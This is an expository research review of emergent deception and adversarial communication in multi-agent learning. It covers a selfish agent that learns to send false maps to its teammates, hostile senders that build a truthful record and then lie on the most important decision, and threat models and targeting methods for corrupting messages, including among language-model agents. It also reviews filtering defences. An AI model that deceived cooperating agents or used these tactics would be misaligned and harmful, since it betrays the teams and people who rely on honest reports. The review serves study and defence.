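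In this equilibrium the conflict makes reports vague but does not mislead the agent on average. With b = 0.1, the agent's mean squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing. A completely trusting agent would do better. The scout would report x + 0.1 where the corridor allows it, so the agent would miss by at most 0.1 and its squared error would be at most 0.01. Believing a sender with slightly different aims therefore causes only small errors, whereas a suspicious agent loses much of the information. The two-door scout is more dangerous because it wants the agent to fail, so its lies do the agent as much harm as possible.

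In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a sender that had to learn its policy by trial and error, using Q-learning, the same kind of value estimation as in RIAL. The receiver always knew the sender's current policy and responded optimally. In simulations with 21 possible states and no conflict of interest, senders that began with uninformative messages always ended with at least 98% of the benefit of full information, but never all of it. Because the sender occasionally experimented with random messages, the receiver responded cautiously, and the sender learned to exaggerate to compensate.

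When Calvano and colleagues gave the sender a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, its code never settled. The sender kept inflating its reports and the receiver kept reinterpreting them, yet on average both did better than in the best equilibrium of the original game. That result depends on the receiver adjusting at once, which agents whose policies are frozen after training don't do. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver that adapted more slowly than the sender might get less information, and communication could even collapse into babbling, but they did not test this.

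A second informed scout can make honesty easier to sustain. Sobel describes games in which two senders both know the state and the receiver responds to conflicting reports with an action that neither sender likes. If the senders' biases are small compared with the range of possible actions, both can do best by telling the truth. The receiver doesn't have to work out who lied, so it needs no majority. *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) shows that when senders observe the state imperfectly and the set of possible states is large enough, there are equilibria that come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the senders' errors shrink. But this deterrent fails against a scout that wants the agent to fail, because that scout welcomes any action bad enough to punish the disagreement.

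### Senders that earn trust and then spend it

Receivers often learn about a sender from its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver that is unsure of the sender's motives and can judge them only by the sender's actions. A sender becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Even a hostile sender therefore has a reason to be truthful for a while, and the theory describes when it benefits from using its reputation to deceive.

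In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) tested a game of this kind on people. Each sender and receiver played 20 rounds. In every round, the sender saw whether the state was 0 or 1 and sent a message. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1, earning more the closer it was to the state, and afterward learned whether the message had been true. In the main version, 20% of the senders were computers that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more when the receiver did badly. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

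About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round. If all the players had reasoned perfectly about each other, only about 14% would have done so. These senders earned more than those who behaved differently. Across the versions of the experiment, Ettinger and Jehiel found that most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no extra caution in the round that mattered most.

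The experimenters had told receivers that human senders lie half the time on average. A receiver might take this to mean that they lie half the time in every round, whatever has happened before. After four true messages, its belief that the sender is a truthful computer would rise from 0.2 to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴) = 0.8

and it would put the chance of a lie in the fifth round at 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. An agent at the two doors with the same belief would follow the scout, since 10% is well below the 30% threshold. But if every hostile scout tells the truth four times and lies on the fifth report, the four true reports don't help the agent tell hostile scouts from honest ones. The chance of a lie is then 80%, and an agent that follows the scout succeeds 20% of the time instead of 70%.

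To build trust, the scout has to send true reports, which help the agent. Suppose the scout gains 1 whenever the agent fails at an ordinary door and W when it fails at the fifth. If the agent ignores the scout throughout, it fails 30% of the time, and the scout's expected gain is 0.3 × (4 + W). If the scout tells the truth about the first four doors and lies about the fifth, and the agent follows all five reports, the scout gains only W. The scout therefore gains more by deceiving the agent when W is more than about 1.7. A good record on minor decisions is weak evidence that a sender will be truthful about a major one if the sender knows which decisions are major.

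Ettinger and Jehiel's human subjects behaved somewhat differently after playing the game several times. A learning agent could make the same mistake for another reason, if its training never included a sender that told the truth for a while and then lied.

### A yardstick for defences

A defence against false messages has to do well on two counts. Write B for the no-communication baseline and C for the clean return without the defence. Let D be the clean return with the defence, and let A be the attacked return with it. Then

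share of the communication gain kept = (D − B) / (C − B)

margin under attack = A − B

When every message is honest, the share is 100% if the defence doesn't reduce the team's performance, and 0% if the team does only as well as it would without messages. The margin is positive if the team still does better under the named attack than agents without messages. In the table's attacked case, one scout always lies. The rows with three scouts use majority vote as the undefended policy, because it is the best way to use honest scouts at these accuracies.

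| Rule | Clean success | Attacked success | Share of gain kept | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the scouts | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0 points |
| One perfect scout, always follow | 100% | 0% | 100% | −70 points |
| One perfect scout, follow half the time | 85% | 35% | 50% | −35 points |
| Three scouts, 90% accurate, majority | 97.2% | 81% | 100% | +11 points |
| Three scouts, 90% accurate, unanimous or use sensor | 91.8% | 69.3% | 80% | −0.7 points |
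| Three scouts, 80% accurate, majority | 89.6% | 64% | 100% | −6 points |
| Three scouts, 80% accurate, unanimous or use sensor | 84.8% | 67.2% | 76% | −2.8 points |

The share is unreliable when the communication gain is small compared with the spread between training runs, as it was for CommNet on the four-junction traffic task. The share can exceed 100%, for instance if a defence removes honest errors as well as lies. The margin applies only to the attack used to measure it, and an adaptive attacker may do more damage than a scout that always lies.

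Even when the margin is negative, agents do better on average by listening if the probability of an attack, q, is below (D − B) / (D − A), provided that A < B < D. This limit is 30% for a single perfect scout and 77% for a majority vote among scouts that are 80% accurate, so the vote is worth using unless one scout is very likely to be a liar. The calculation assumes that attacks are equally likely at every door. A scout that lies in only one report in five is below both limits, but it can still do serious harm if it saves that lie for the most important door.

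## Do agents learn to deceive without being told to?

In these examples, we assumed that the scout lies. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent would learn to lie when its reward function had no term for lying. They trained a cooperative team, then replaced one member with an agent that learned only to increase its own reward. This agent began to send its teammates false information and earned more than twice as much reward as a selfish agent that could not send messages.

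### A shared channel and three tasks

The agents move on a grid in which obstacles block some squares. Each agent sees only the squares around it and can exchange messages only with agents within a set distance. An encoder network turns agent i's view into a list of numbers, which is its first message. Neighbours combine the messages they receive and pass them on, so information can travel several steps, or hops, across the team. Agent i ends up with

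x′ᵢ = Σₖ [SᵏX]ᵢ Hₖ

where X contains every agent's message, S records which agents are in range of each other, and SᵏX collects what arrives over k hops. Training sets the weights Hₖ for each hop. Another network then converts x′ᵢ into probabilities for the agent's actions. Gradients can flow through the whole channel during training, as they do in DIAL. In the first stage, all the agents share the same parameters, and training increases the sum of their individual rewards.

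In the coverage task, six agents must visit all the free squares of a 24-by-24 grid, and an agent earns 1 for entering a square that no agent has visited. In split coverage, the six agents start in the left half of the grid and earn rewards only for squares in the right half, which they reach through a single opening. In path planning, 16 agents in a 12-by-12 warehouse each have their own goal square, and each earns 1 for every time step, out of 50, that it spends there. Only one agent can occupy a square at a time. The agents don't observe each other's positions, so they need messages to stay out of each other's way.

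### How reward alone produces false messages

In the second stage, Blumenkamp and Prorok gave the selfish agent, n, its own encoder and weights and kept the rest of the team fixed. They adjusted the selfish agent's parameters θₙ in the direction

gₙ = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) Aₙ(s) ]

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θₙ. Here πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ given what all the agents observe, and Aₙ(s) measures how much better than expected the selfish agent did. The sum includes the teammates' actions because the selfish agent's messages influence them. If a teammate turns left and the selfish agent then earns more than expected, the update changes the selfish agent's messages so that the teammate is more likely to turn left next time.

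Suppose a teammate at a junction can enter a corridor of unvisited squares or one that the team has already covered. The selfish agent gets more reward if it has the unvisited squares to itself. A message that makes the new corridor look covered sends the teammate the other way. Training reinforces messages that increase the agent's reward, whether or not they are true, so it reinforces this one.

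Nobody told the agent to lie, but this training method made lying easy to learn. The gradient passed through the teammates' networks, so it showed how a small change in a message would change the teammates' actions. The selfish agent also trained for longer than the team had: 40 million time steps against 20 million in coverage, 15 million against 2 million in split coverage, and 35 million against 16 million in path planning. An agent without access to its teammates' networks would have to find useful lies by trial and error, as a RIAL agent finds useful messages, and might take much longer.

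In the third stage, the cooperative agents resumed training with the selfish agent present. The table gives average returns per agent. The ± figures are standard deviations over 100 test episodes, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team, with messages | 67.1 ± 2.8 | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 29.1 ± 6.0 |
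| Cooperative team, no messages | 63.2 ± 5.9 | 38.9 ± 11.0 | 22.4 ± 6.6 |
| Selfish agent cannot send: team | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 28.0 ± 6.6 |
| Selfish agent cannot send: selfish agent | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 17.8 ± 19.8 |
| Selfish agent can send: team | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 8.9 ± 4.3 |
| Selfish agent can send: selfish agent | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 37.7 ± 10.1 |
| After retraining: team | 60.8 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 1.4 | 27.1 ± 5.0 |
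| After retraining: selfish agent | 32.9 ± 13.3 | 10.4 ± 6.8 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |

### Who gained and who lost

Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. The honest agents' average fell below the no-communication baseline in all three tasks, by 17.6 points in coverage, 13.5 in path planning and 4.1 in split coverage, though the split coverage gap was well within the spread of the baseline.

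In the two coverage tasks, the lies mostly moved reward from the teammates to the selfish agent. The selfish agent gained about 58 points in coverage and 63 in split coverage, while its five teammates together lost about 65 and 64. In path planning, the lies caused a much larger net loss. The selfish agent gained about 20 points, while the other 15 agents together lost about 287. All 16 agents could have reached their goals, so the selfish agent did not need to take reward from anyone, but its training gave no weight to the delays it caused.

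Comparisons with the first two rows need care because the team's composition changed. The figures for the cooperative team also don't fit a team of six. Six agents averaging 67.1 in coverage would have entered 403 new squares, but the grid has only about 346 free squares. Five agents averaging 52.9 in split coverage would have entered 264.5, about the same as the whole group's total in each later condition (264 or 265). The first two rows therefore seem to describe either a team of five or the total of a team of six divided by five.

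After retraining, the honest agents recovered most of what they had lost. In split coverage they averaged 50.8, nearly 12 points more than a team without messages, so communication was clearly still helping them. In path planning they averaged 27.1, against 22.4 without messages, but the spreads overlap. In coverage they averaged 60.8, no better than the 63.2 of a team without messages. If that team had only five members, part of the difference is due to the selfish agent, which was still taking about 33 squares. But messages had added only 3.9 points in coverage to begin with, so there was little for retraining to recover.

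After retraining, the selfish agent did worse than if it had never been able to send messages. One possible reason is that its teammates learned to reverse its messages and go to the squares it marked as covered.

### Reading the messages

The returns show that the messages changed what the teammates did, but they don't show what the messages meant. To decode them, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter network on 50,000 samples to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observation from its message. On new messages, it reconstructed the cooperative agents' observations significantly more accurately than the selfish agent's. In the coverage tasks, the selfish agent's decoded messages showed a false map of where it had been, and in path planning they showed a false goal.

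A poor reconstruction doesn't show that the selfish agent's messages misled anyone. The agent had its own encoder, so its messages could have been in a code unfamiliar to the interpreter, which will produce some map from any list of numbers. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an interpreter on x′ᵢ, the combined information that each agent holds after the exchange. The decoded result resembled the team's true coverage without the selfish agent's messages, but contained false information when they were included. This is better evidence because the receivers choose their actions from x′ᵢ.

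No independent replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) comes closest, since it reuses the coverage task to test a defence.

### Competition for a limited resource

Blumenkamp and Prorok also tested whether the lies depended on competition. They closed the opening between the two halves of the split grid and put the selfish agent alone in the left half, while the others covered the right half. Messages could still cross the barrier. The selfish agent learned to cover its own half, and neither its return nor the team's depended on whether it could send messages. When it shared the right half with the others, returns again depended on whether it could send messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that adversarial communication emerges when agents draw rewards from a finite pool or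 compete for resources.

The experiment does not separate the effect of competition from the effect of having any reason to influence teammates. With the barrier closed, the teammates could neither take the selfish agent's squares nor help it, so it gained nothing by influencing them. Separating the two would require a task in which well-informed teammates raise the selfish agent's reward. The same update rule should then favour accurate messages.

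An older experiment with robots found a similar effect of competition, though the robots withheld signals instead of sending false ones. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) let robots evolve in an arena with a food source, where they could emit blue light that the others could see. Early generations learned to find the food while emitting light at random, so lights clustered around the food and revealed its location. After about 500 generations, around 60% of the robots never lit up near food, according to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. A third of the robots were strongly attracted to blue light and another third avoided it.

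Competition between teams can improve communication within them. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) distinguishes competition for resources, where one side's gain is the other's loss, from competition for performance, where both sides can improve. When a team competed for performance with a similar team, its members developed a shared language faster and performed more accurately on new cases. Teammates were not competing with each other, so they still had an incentive to share information.

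### When receivers can stop listening

Conflict can also keep agents from communicating. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only how much the items were worth to itself. The two took turns making proposals until one accepted, and both earned nothing if they ran out of turns. In one version, neither could see the other's proposals, but they could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols. These symbols were cheap talk, so they did not have to match the sender's proposal.

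Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols. Their joint reward was 0.75 ± 0.22 of the maximum with cheap talk and 0.77 ± 0.22 with no channel. When both agents earned the sum of their rewards, they reached 0.99 ± 0.02 with cheap talk and 0.95 ± 0.11 without it. Cao and colleagues then trained a classifier to recover the second agent's private values from the messages. The classifier was right 81% of the time for agents that shared their reward and 25% for selfish ones, compared with 20% when its inputs were blank. Most of the selfish agents' messages repeated a single symbol.

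The selfish agents did negotiate successfully when they could see each other's proposals, which became binding once accepted. They divided the items roughly equally, and each got more than half of the value available to it. Cao and colleagues suspect that cheap talk failed partly because the agents had no memory of earlier games, so neither could punish the other for a misleading message.

Both experiments involved conflict over limited goods, but only Blumenkamp and Prorok's produced lies that worked. Their selfish agent joined a team that had already learned to rely on messages and could not change its policy. In the negotiation game, both agents learned from scratch at the same time, and selfish pairs ended up in something like a babbling equilibrium. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* explains that reliance on messages should not last when receivers can learn,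 because senders that serve only themselves discourage others from paying attention. But in simulations of a biased sender, Calvano and colleagues found that a receiver that adjusts doesn't always have to stop listening.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) varies the degree of competition between the two sides in a modified sender-receiver game. With standard learning algorithms, agents learned to communicate even when their interests partly conflicted, and the amount of communication was proportional to how cooperative the game was. The failure of cheap talk in the negotiation game therefore doesn't mean that every conflict of interest prevents communication.

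### Is "deception" the right word?

Whether an agent that only maximises reward can deceive depends on the definition of deception. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) cites Bond and Robinson (1988), who define it as false communication that benefits the communicator. The definition does not refer to what the communicator thinks, so it can apply to fireflies and neural networks as well as to people. The selfish agent's messages fit this definition if the interpreters decoded them correctly.

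A stricter view of deception requires intent. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a test for intent that uses only behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been content with a different policy had that outcome been guaranteed. In one example, a defender hides its weakness so that an opponent will not attack. The defender would choose the honest policy if the opponent were certain not to attack, so it bluffs with the intent to prevent an attack.

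The test gives a mixed result for the selfish agent. If its teammates were certain to leave the best squares alone, it would gain nothing from false messages, and the experiment with the closed barrier suggests that training would then not produce them. But the network's parameters are fixed once training ends, so the agent would keep sending the same false maps to teammates that had stopped responding to them. In this behavioural sense, the intent therefore belongs to the agent together with its learning algorithm, which would stop producing false maps if they no longer helped the agent. The case for calling it intent is stronger when a sender predicts what a receiver will infer and plans around it, as the agents in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* do.

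The selfish agent's messages can fairly be called deceptive, as long as the word isn't taken to imply malice. Blumenkamp and Prorok stress that such agents need not be adversarial by design, since their training only leaves out other agents' rewards. A designer can therefore end up with a lying agent without giving it a hostile goal. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *Evolving Deception* (2026) report similar behaviour in language-model agents with competing incentives.

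### What retraining against one liar leaves open

Blumenkamp and Prorok describe adversarial communication as "neutralized" when the other agents can adapt. Their experiment shows this for a single liar whose policy stayed fixed while the team adapted to it over many episodes. If the selfish agent resumed training against the new team, it might find different lies that worked. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave continued learning by both sides, and teams with more than one selfish agent, to future work.

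A deceptive agent that kept learning might also lie less often. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models populations in which signals can settle into a mixture of honesty and deception, depending on the level of punishment. In such a mixture, most signals are honest, so they are still worth following, and senders gain a little extra from an occasional lie. A team that has learned to recognise a sender that always lies may have no defence against one that lies only occasionally.

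Retraining also takes time and a reward signal, and the team keeps losing reward until it adapts. A fleet of robots with fixed software would have to detect the problem, collect new experience and install new policies before it benefited from retraining.

The results don't show how the honest agents protected themselves, either. They may have learned to spot the selfish agent's messages, to reinterpret them or to rely less on messages from anyone. They probably didn't ignore all messages in split coverage, because the retrained team did much better there than a team without messages, but they may have done so in coverage. To find out, one would replace the selfish agent with an honest one and measure the retrained team's return. Blumenkamp and Prorok do not report that figure, so it is unknown how much return this protection loses the team when every sender is honest.

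## How can messages be corrupted, and how much damage follows?

The selfish agent that Blumenkamp and Prorok trained was a member of the team. It sent false messages to every teammate in range and kept the same policy while the others adapted to it. An attacker could instead alter messages on their way to a single drone, or change the false messages whenever the drone stops acting on them. Assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do make up a *threat model*, and any result about damage or protection holds only for the threat model it was obtained under.

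### Five parts of a threat model

| Question | Easier case for the defender | Why it is easier | Harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who corrupts the message? | An interceptor outside the team | Cryptography can block or reveal the change | A member that lies, or one that an attacker has hijacked |
| How many messages? | A minority | Honest reports on the same fact can outvote false ones | A majority, or the only report |
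| How far can each one change? | A small distance | The honest message must be close to the one received | Any replacement |
| Who receives the false version? | One victim | Teammates still have the honest version to compare | Every receiver |
| Does the attacker adapt? | No | The team can learn the attacker's habits | Yes |

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-agent learning, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) distinguish altering an existing message from sending a new malicious one. They expect altered messages to be harder to defend against because these messages appear to come from a trusted sender, but the attacker also has to intercept them, which may be difficult. Authentication can show who sent a message and whether it changed on the way. It doesn't help if an attacker hacks the sender and changes the message before it leaves. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) include this case in their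 threat model in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) also models a hijacked team member. Such a member can be especially hard to spot because its good record is genuine.

Researchers studying language-model agents make similar distinctions. *ACIArena* (2026) separates agents that produce harmful messages themselves from attackers who tamper with messages in transit. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), the attacker controls a member but cannot forge other members' messages or see what they send each other. Malicious members also cannot collude. These limits help a receiver greatly, because it knows which agent sent each report and a malicious agent cannot pose as several senders.

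Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can change fewer than half of the messages a victim receives. In a team of ten, each agent receives nine messages, so at most four can be false. They consider this limit realistic because an attacker needs resources to control each channel. The argument is weaker if all the agents run the same software.

Many studies limit how far an attacker can change a message. If a false position report can be off by at most a metre, the receiver still knows the true position to within a metre. But as Sun and colleagues point out, swapping one word in a sentence can be a large numerical change and still look normal. When agents learn their own code, the attacker may have even less reason to keep changes small. Standen and colleagues note in their survey that people may be unable to read these messages, so a complete replacement could look no stranger than the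 original.

A lie broadcast to the whole team leaves no agent with a truthful version of the message, and according to the survey, such attacks are likely to be highly effective. But broadcasting prevents the sender from telling different agents different things, which traitors can do in the Byzantine generals problem.

An adaptive attacker can exploit how a receiver combines messages. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent moves to the average of the coordinates it receives. An attacker who controls one of nine reports can shift that average by 100 metres by moving the report's coordinates 900 metres. Attackers may know the victim's policy, including its network's parameters (*white-box*), or may not (*black-box*).

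A Dec-POMDP cannot model an attacker with its own goal, because all its agents share one reward. The survey therefore uses a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent has its own reward. It also limits how much the attacker can change the input, which parts it can change, and when it can attack.

### Why false messages are hard to notice

Anyone watching can see that something is wrong if the large drone flies into a wall, but if it sends "east" instead of "west", the message has the same form as an honest one. Sun and colleagues add that an agent forced to take bad actions earns less reward, which draws attention to it. If someone alters an agent's messages in transit, the agent still behaves normally, so its teammates have little reason to suspect its reports.

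The victim then makes the visible mistake. The small drone flies to the wrong wing, although its policy and sensors are working as intended. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* describes how an attacker may deliberately get an honest agent to carry out a harmful action, so that a simple search for the culprit finds the wrong agent.

### Changing an action does not always cause harm

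Of the survey's 57 papers, only two altered messages between agents, and only two, including Blumenkamp and Prorok's, had agents send malicious messages of their own. Most of the others changed what an agent observed or did. Standen, Kim and Szabo, who wrote the survey, later ran a large experiment on altered messages. Their paper, *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), distinguishes *attack success*, where an altered message changes the victim's action, from *attack impact*, the effect of that change on the team's performance.

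Suppose an agent estimates the values of three actions at 10, 9.9 and 2. A false message that moves it from the first action to the second succeeds, but the team loses only about 0.1. If the message moves it to the third, the team loses about 8, though this is usually harder because the message has to change the agent's estimates much more. If the first attack works 90% of the time and the second 30%, the expected losses are 0.09 and 2.4, so the attack that succeeds less often does far more damage on average.

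Standen and colleagues tested attacks in five environments. In a navigation game, three agents look for a landmark and gather there. In two versions of PredatorPrey, three predators chase six prey that move at random. One of these versions also allows diagonal moves. In two versions of TrafficJunction, cars choose only between stopping and going. The small version has one junction and up to five cars, and the large one has four junctions and up to 20 cars.

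The agents either shared their full observations or used RIAL with four possible messages. At each attacked step, the attacker could alter messages to only one agent, and only by a limited amount. Attacks occurred on roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of time steps, and there were 30 scenarios in all. The table shows results for the large TrafficJunction with shared observations and attacks on about half the steps. MMR, ML and ST are existing rules for choosing when to attack, which Standen and colleagues extended to choose the victim too.

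| Attack | Attacked steps on which the victim's action changed | Return | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −28.2 | 0.14 |
| MMR | 100% | −29.4 | 0.16 |
| ML | 100% | −58.0 | 2.83 |
| ST | 96% | −188.7 | 15.23 |
| New method, weighted version | 99% | −210.6 | 17.29 |
| New method, maximum version | 99% | −218.4 | 18.03 |

MMR changed the victim's action every time but did almost no harm. A car has only two actions, so every successful attack switched it from stop to go or from go to stop. The difference in damage must therefore come mainly from which cars each attack targeted and when. Stopping for one step on an empty road does little harm, but moving into an occupied square causes a collision. ST attacks when the victim's estimates for its best and worst actions differ most, so it tends to strike when the choice matters.

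The new method also measures how strongly the victim's estimates respond to each incoming message. Its maximum version aims for the action the victim considers worst, while the weighted version balances harm against the chance of success. Standen and colleagues also ran a version that aimed only to change the victim's action. In the setting shown in the table, it left the return at about −32, close to the clean return. One likely reason is that an agent is easiest to sway when it is nearly indifferent between its options, which is when its choice matters least.

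### How large the effects were

Damage varied widely between tasks. With shared observations and attacks on about 75% of steps, the weighted version lowered the return from 35.6 to 17.1 in diagonal PredatorPrey, and the maximum version lowered it from 42.4 to 31.4 in the other PredatorPrey game. In the small TrafficJunction, the return fell from −1.33 to −18.3.

RIAL teams lost much less. In the large TrafficJunction, their return was −25.8 without an attack and −32.8 under the worst attack. But RIAL's four messages are pairs of numbers such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at least 2 apart, and the attacker could move a message by at most 1, so it could get no more than halfway to another valid message. Standen and colleagues suggest correcting each received message to the nearest valid one. This would remove small changes, so the attacker would have to replace whole messages. Their results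 are weak evidence of how well RIAL would withstand such replacements.

They also didn't train a team without messages, so there is no baseline for calculating the communication gain or the margin under attack. RIAL agents that mostly ignored their messages would have looked robust too.

The combined method was the most damaging attack in half of the 30 scenarios, where it improved on the other attacks by 42% on average. In 29 of the 30 scenarios, choosing the most influential messages did about as much damage as choosing messages at random, or more, though the difference was often small. In diagonal PredatorPrey, with shared observations and the weighted version attacking about 75% of steps, the return was 20.8 when the attacker chose messages at random and 17.1 when it chose the most influential ones.

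Some attacks helped the team. In the navigation game with shared observations, attacks on a quarter of the steps generally raised the return, in several cases from 1.56 to about 2. If the agents had been choosing the best actions, changing them could not have improved the average return. Standen and colleagues conclude that their assumption of well-trained agents didn't fully hold. Imperfect training also weakens the attacks, because they rely on the victim's own estimates to find harmful actions.

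The results overstate the risk because the attacker in these experiments had full white-box knowledge, which few real attackers would have, and the agents had no defence. They may understate it in other respects, since an attacker that could replace whole messages or mislead several agents at once might do more damage.

### A few channels carry much of the risk

Damage is also concentrated when the agents are language models. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer-service team in which five agents with different roles decide on refunds, exchanges and repairs. Each agent sees only the records its role requires. The researchers corrupted one channel at a time, replacing its messages with relevant but incorrect information, and measured how often a correct result became wrong. They call this the attack success rate, but it measures the final result, so it is closer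 to what Standen and colleagues call impact.

The most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. A busy channel isn't necessarily important, because the receiver may be able to get the same information elsewhere. Li and colleagues therefore ranked channels by position in the network and by how much the team's accuracy fell when they removed a channel or blanked its messages. When they corrupted the two highest-ranked channels at once, 48% of attacks succeeded, compared with 35% for two random channels and about 26% for the two lowest-ranked.

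Corrupting more of the highest-ranked channels made little difference, with 46% success when three were corrupted and 47% when five were. Which messages an attacker controls can therefore matter more than how many. The comparison at five channels is less informative because it involved corrupting every channel in two of the eight network layouts.

### What makes the damage large

Corrupted messages can do more damage when agents depend on one sender. In the customer-service task, corrupting a single channel succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain, and about 10% when every agent could message every other. An agent in a chain hears only from the one before it, so it can't check that message against another report. A coordinator creates a similar weakness. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) finds that a malicious agent may do only limited harm in a centralised team, but the team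 can become highly vulnerable if that agent is the coordinator.

False messages also do more damage when the team cannot undo its mistakes. Suppose they cause a wrong move on 1% of steps in a 50-step task. If the agent can reverse each wrong move with one more, it loses one step on average. If any wrong move ends the task, the agent fails about 39% of the time, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39. A predator that turns the wrong way can usually try again, but cars cannot undo a collision. The small drone has battery for only one trip, so a single false report is enough to make it fail.

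Some tasks also need every member to get it right. The reward in the navigation game is

R = 0.05 × (g² + g − n) / n

where n is the number of agents and g is the number at the landmark. With three agents, the team earns 0.15 per step if all three are there and 0.05 if one is missing, so misleading one agent costs the team two-thirds of that reward. When the maximum version attacked about 75% of steps against teams that shared observations, the average number of agents that reached the landmark fell by 16%, from 2.7 to 2.27, but the return fell by 69%, from 1.56 to 0.48. Part of that loss may come from agents arriving late. In the prisoners' riddle, one false switch position could lead a visitor to declare too early and turn the whole team's reward from 1 to −1.

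Damage also grows when a receiver has no information of its own to check a report against. Li and colleagues compared customer service with a debate task in which identical agents all received the same question. The average attack success rate was at most 7% in the debate and up to 35% in customer service. A debating agent can work out the answer itself and reject a false claim. The customer service supervisor hears about a customer's purchase only from the database agent, so it cannot check what it is told. The tasks differ in other ways too, so shared information may not explain the whole gap.

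## Can an agent detect false messages and discount them?

Unlike the customer-service supervisor, an agent with other information to check a message against can estimate how likely the message is to be true and give doubtful messages less weight. The agent may still trust a false message, or discount an honest one that it needed.

### Comparing reports from nearby agents

Two drones that hover close together should report similar surroundings. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) built a filter on this idea in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*. The filter needs messages that describe what the sender sees, so the researchers trained an encoder that turns an observation into a list of numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the observation from that list. An agent's message gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number.

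They combined these networks with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which values at different places follow a joint normal distribution. The model learns from honest observations, without any examples of lies, how strongly two agents' messages should correlate given their relative positions.

An agent then considers three explanations for each message it receives. A truthful message should correlate with those of the sender's neighbours as the model predicts. A plausible lie describes a scene that agents do encounter, but that is unrelated to the sender's surroundings. An implausible lie could be any list of numbers. The agent calculates how well each combination of explanations fits all the messages, and multiplies the result by the combination's prior probability. Six agents give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, but only 13 if at most one agent is lying.

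The confidence cᵢ(j) that agent i has in sender j is the total probability of the combinations in which j is truthful. Agent i uses it as a weight when it adds up the messages:

Σⱼ cᵢ(j) h(zⱼ)

where zⱼ is the content of j's message and h is a learned transformation.

In a simplified case, each message is a single number. Honest values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the values of two nearby drones have a correlation of 0.9. The receiver's own value is 1.5, so an honest neighbour should report about 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Before hearing the message, the receiver thinks the neighbour is 90% likely to be truthful, and the only alternative is a plausible lie. If the neighbour reports 1.2, that probability rises to 98%. If it reports −1, the probability falls below 0.01%.

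If the correlation is 0, a truthful message and a plausible lie have exactly the same distribution, so the probability stays at 90% whatever the neighbour reports. The filter can't distinguish a true report from a plausible lie if no other agent observes anything related to it. In that case, honest senders and liars both keep most of their influence.

The method also assumes that each agent knows its neighbours' true relative positions and that honest agents share one encoder. It evaluates only current messages. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could also check a sender's earlier messages or compare the sender's reports with its actions, but they didn't build either check.

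### How much the filter protects and costs

Mitchell and colleagues tested four kinds of sender. A *faulty* agent sends messages with no aim. A *naive* liar knows the team's policy but does not expect a filter. A *cautious* liar expects some kind of filter and keeps its messages within the normal range. An *omniscient* liar trains against the actual filter.

In one test, six agents each saw a small patch of a picture and had to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. When all six agents were honest, accuracy was 75.0% without the filter and 76.2% with it. A naive liar reduced accuracy to 50.2%, no better than guessing, and the filter restored it to 75.2%. Against an omniscient liar, the filtered team reached only 63.5%. The test did not include a team without messages for comparison.

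The designer also has to set the maximum number of liars the filter allows for. In a team of eight with two cautious liars, accuracy was 57.8% when the filter allowed for one liar and 74.8% when it allowed for two. Overestimating reduced accuracy much less. With one liar, accuracy was 76.8% when the filter allowed for one and 75.1% when it allowed for three.

The second test was the coverage task from Blumenkamp and Prorok's study of selfish agents. The table gives the share of the free area that six agents had covered after 58 steps, the time an ideal team would need to cover all of it.

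| Team | Total covered | Average per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| All honest, no filter | 71.9 ± 7% | 12.0 ± 3% |
| All honest, filter | 70.4 ± 7% | 11.7 ± 3% |
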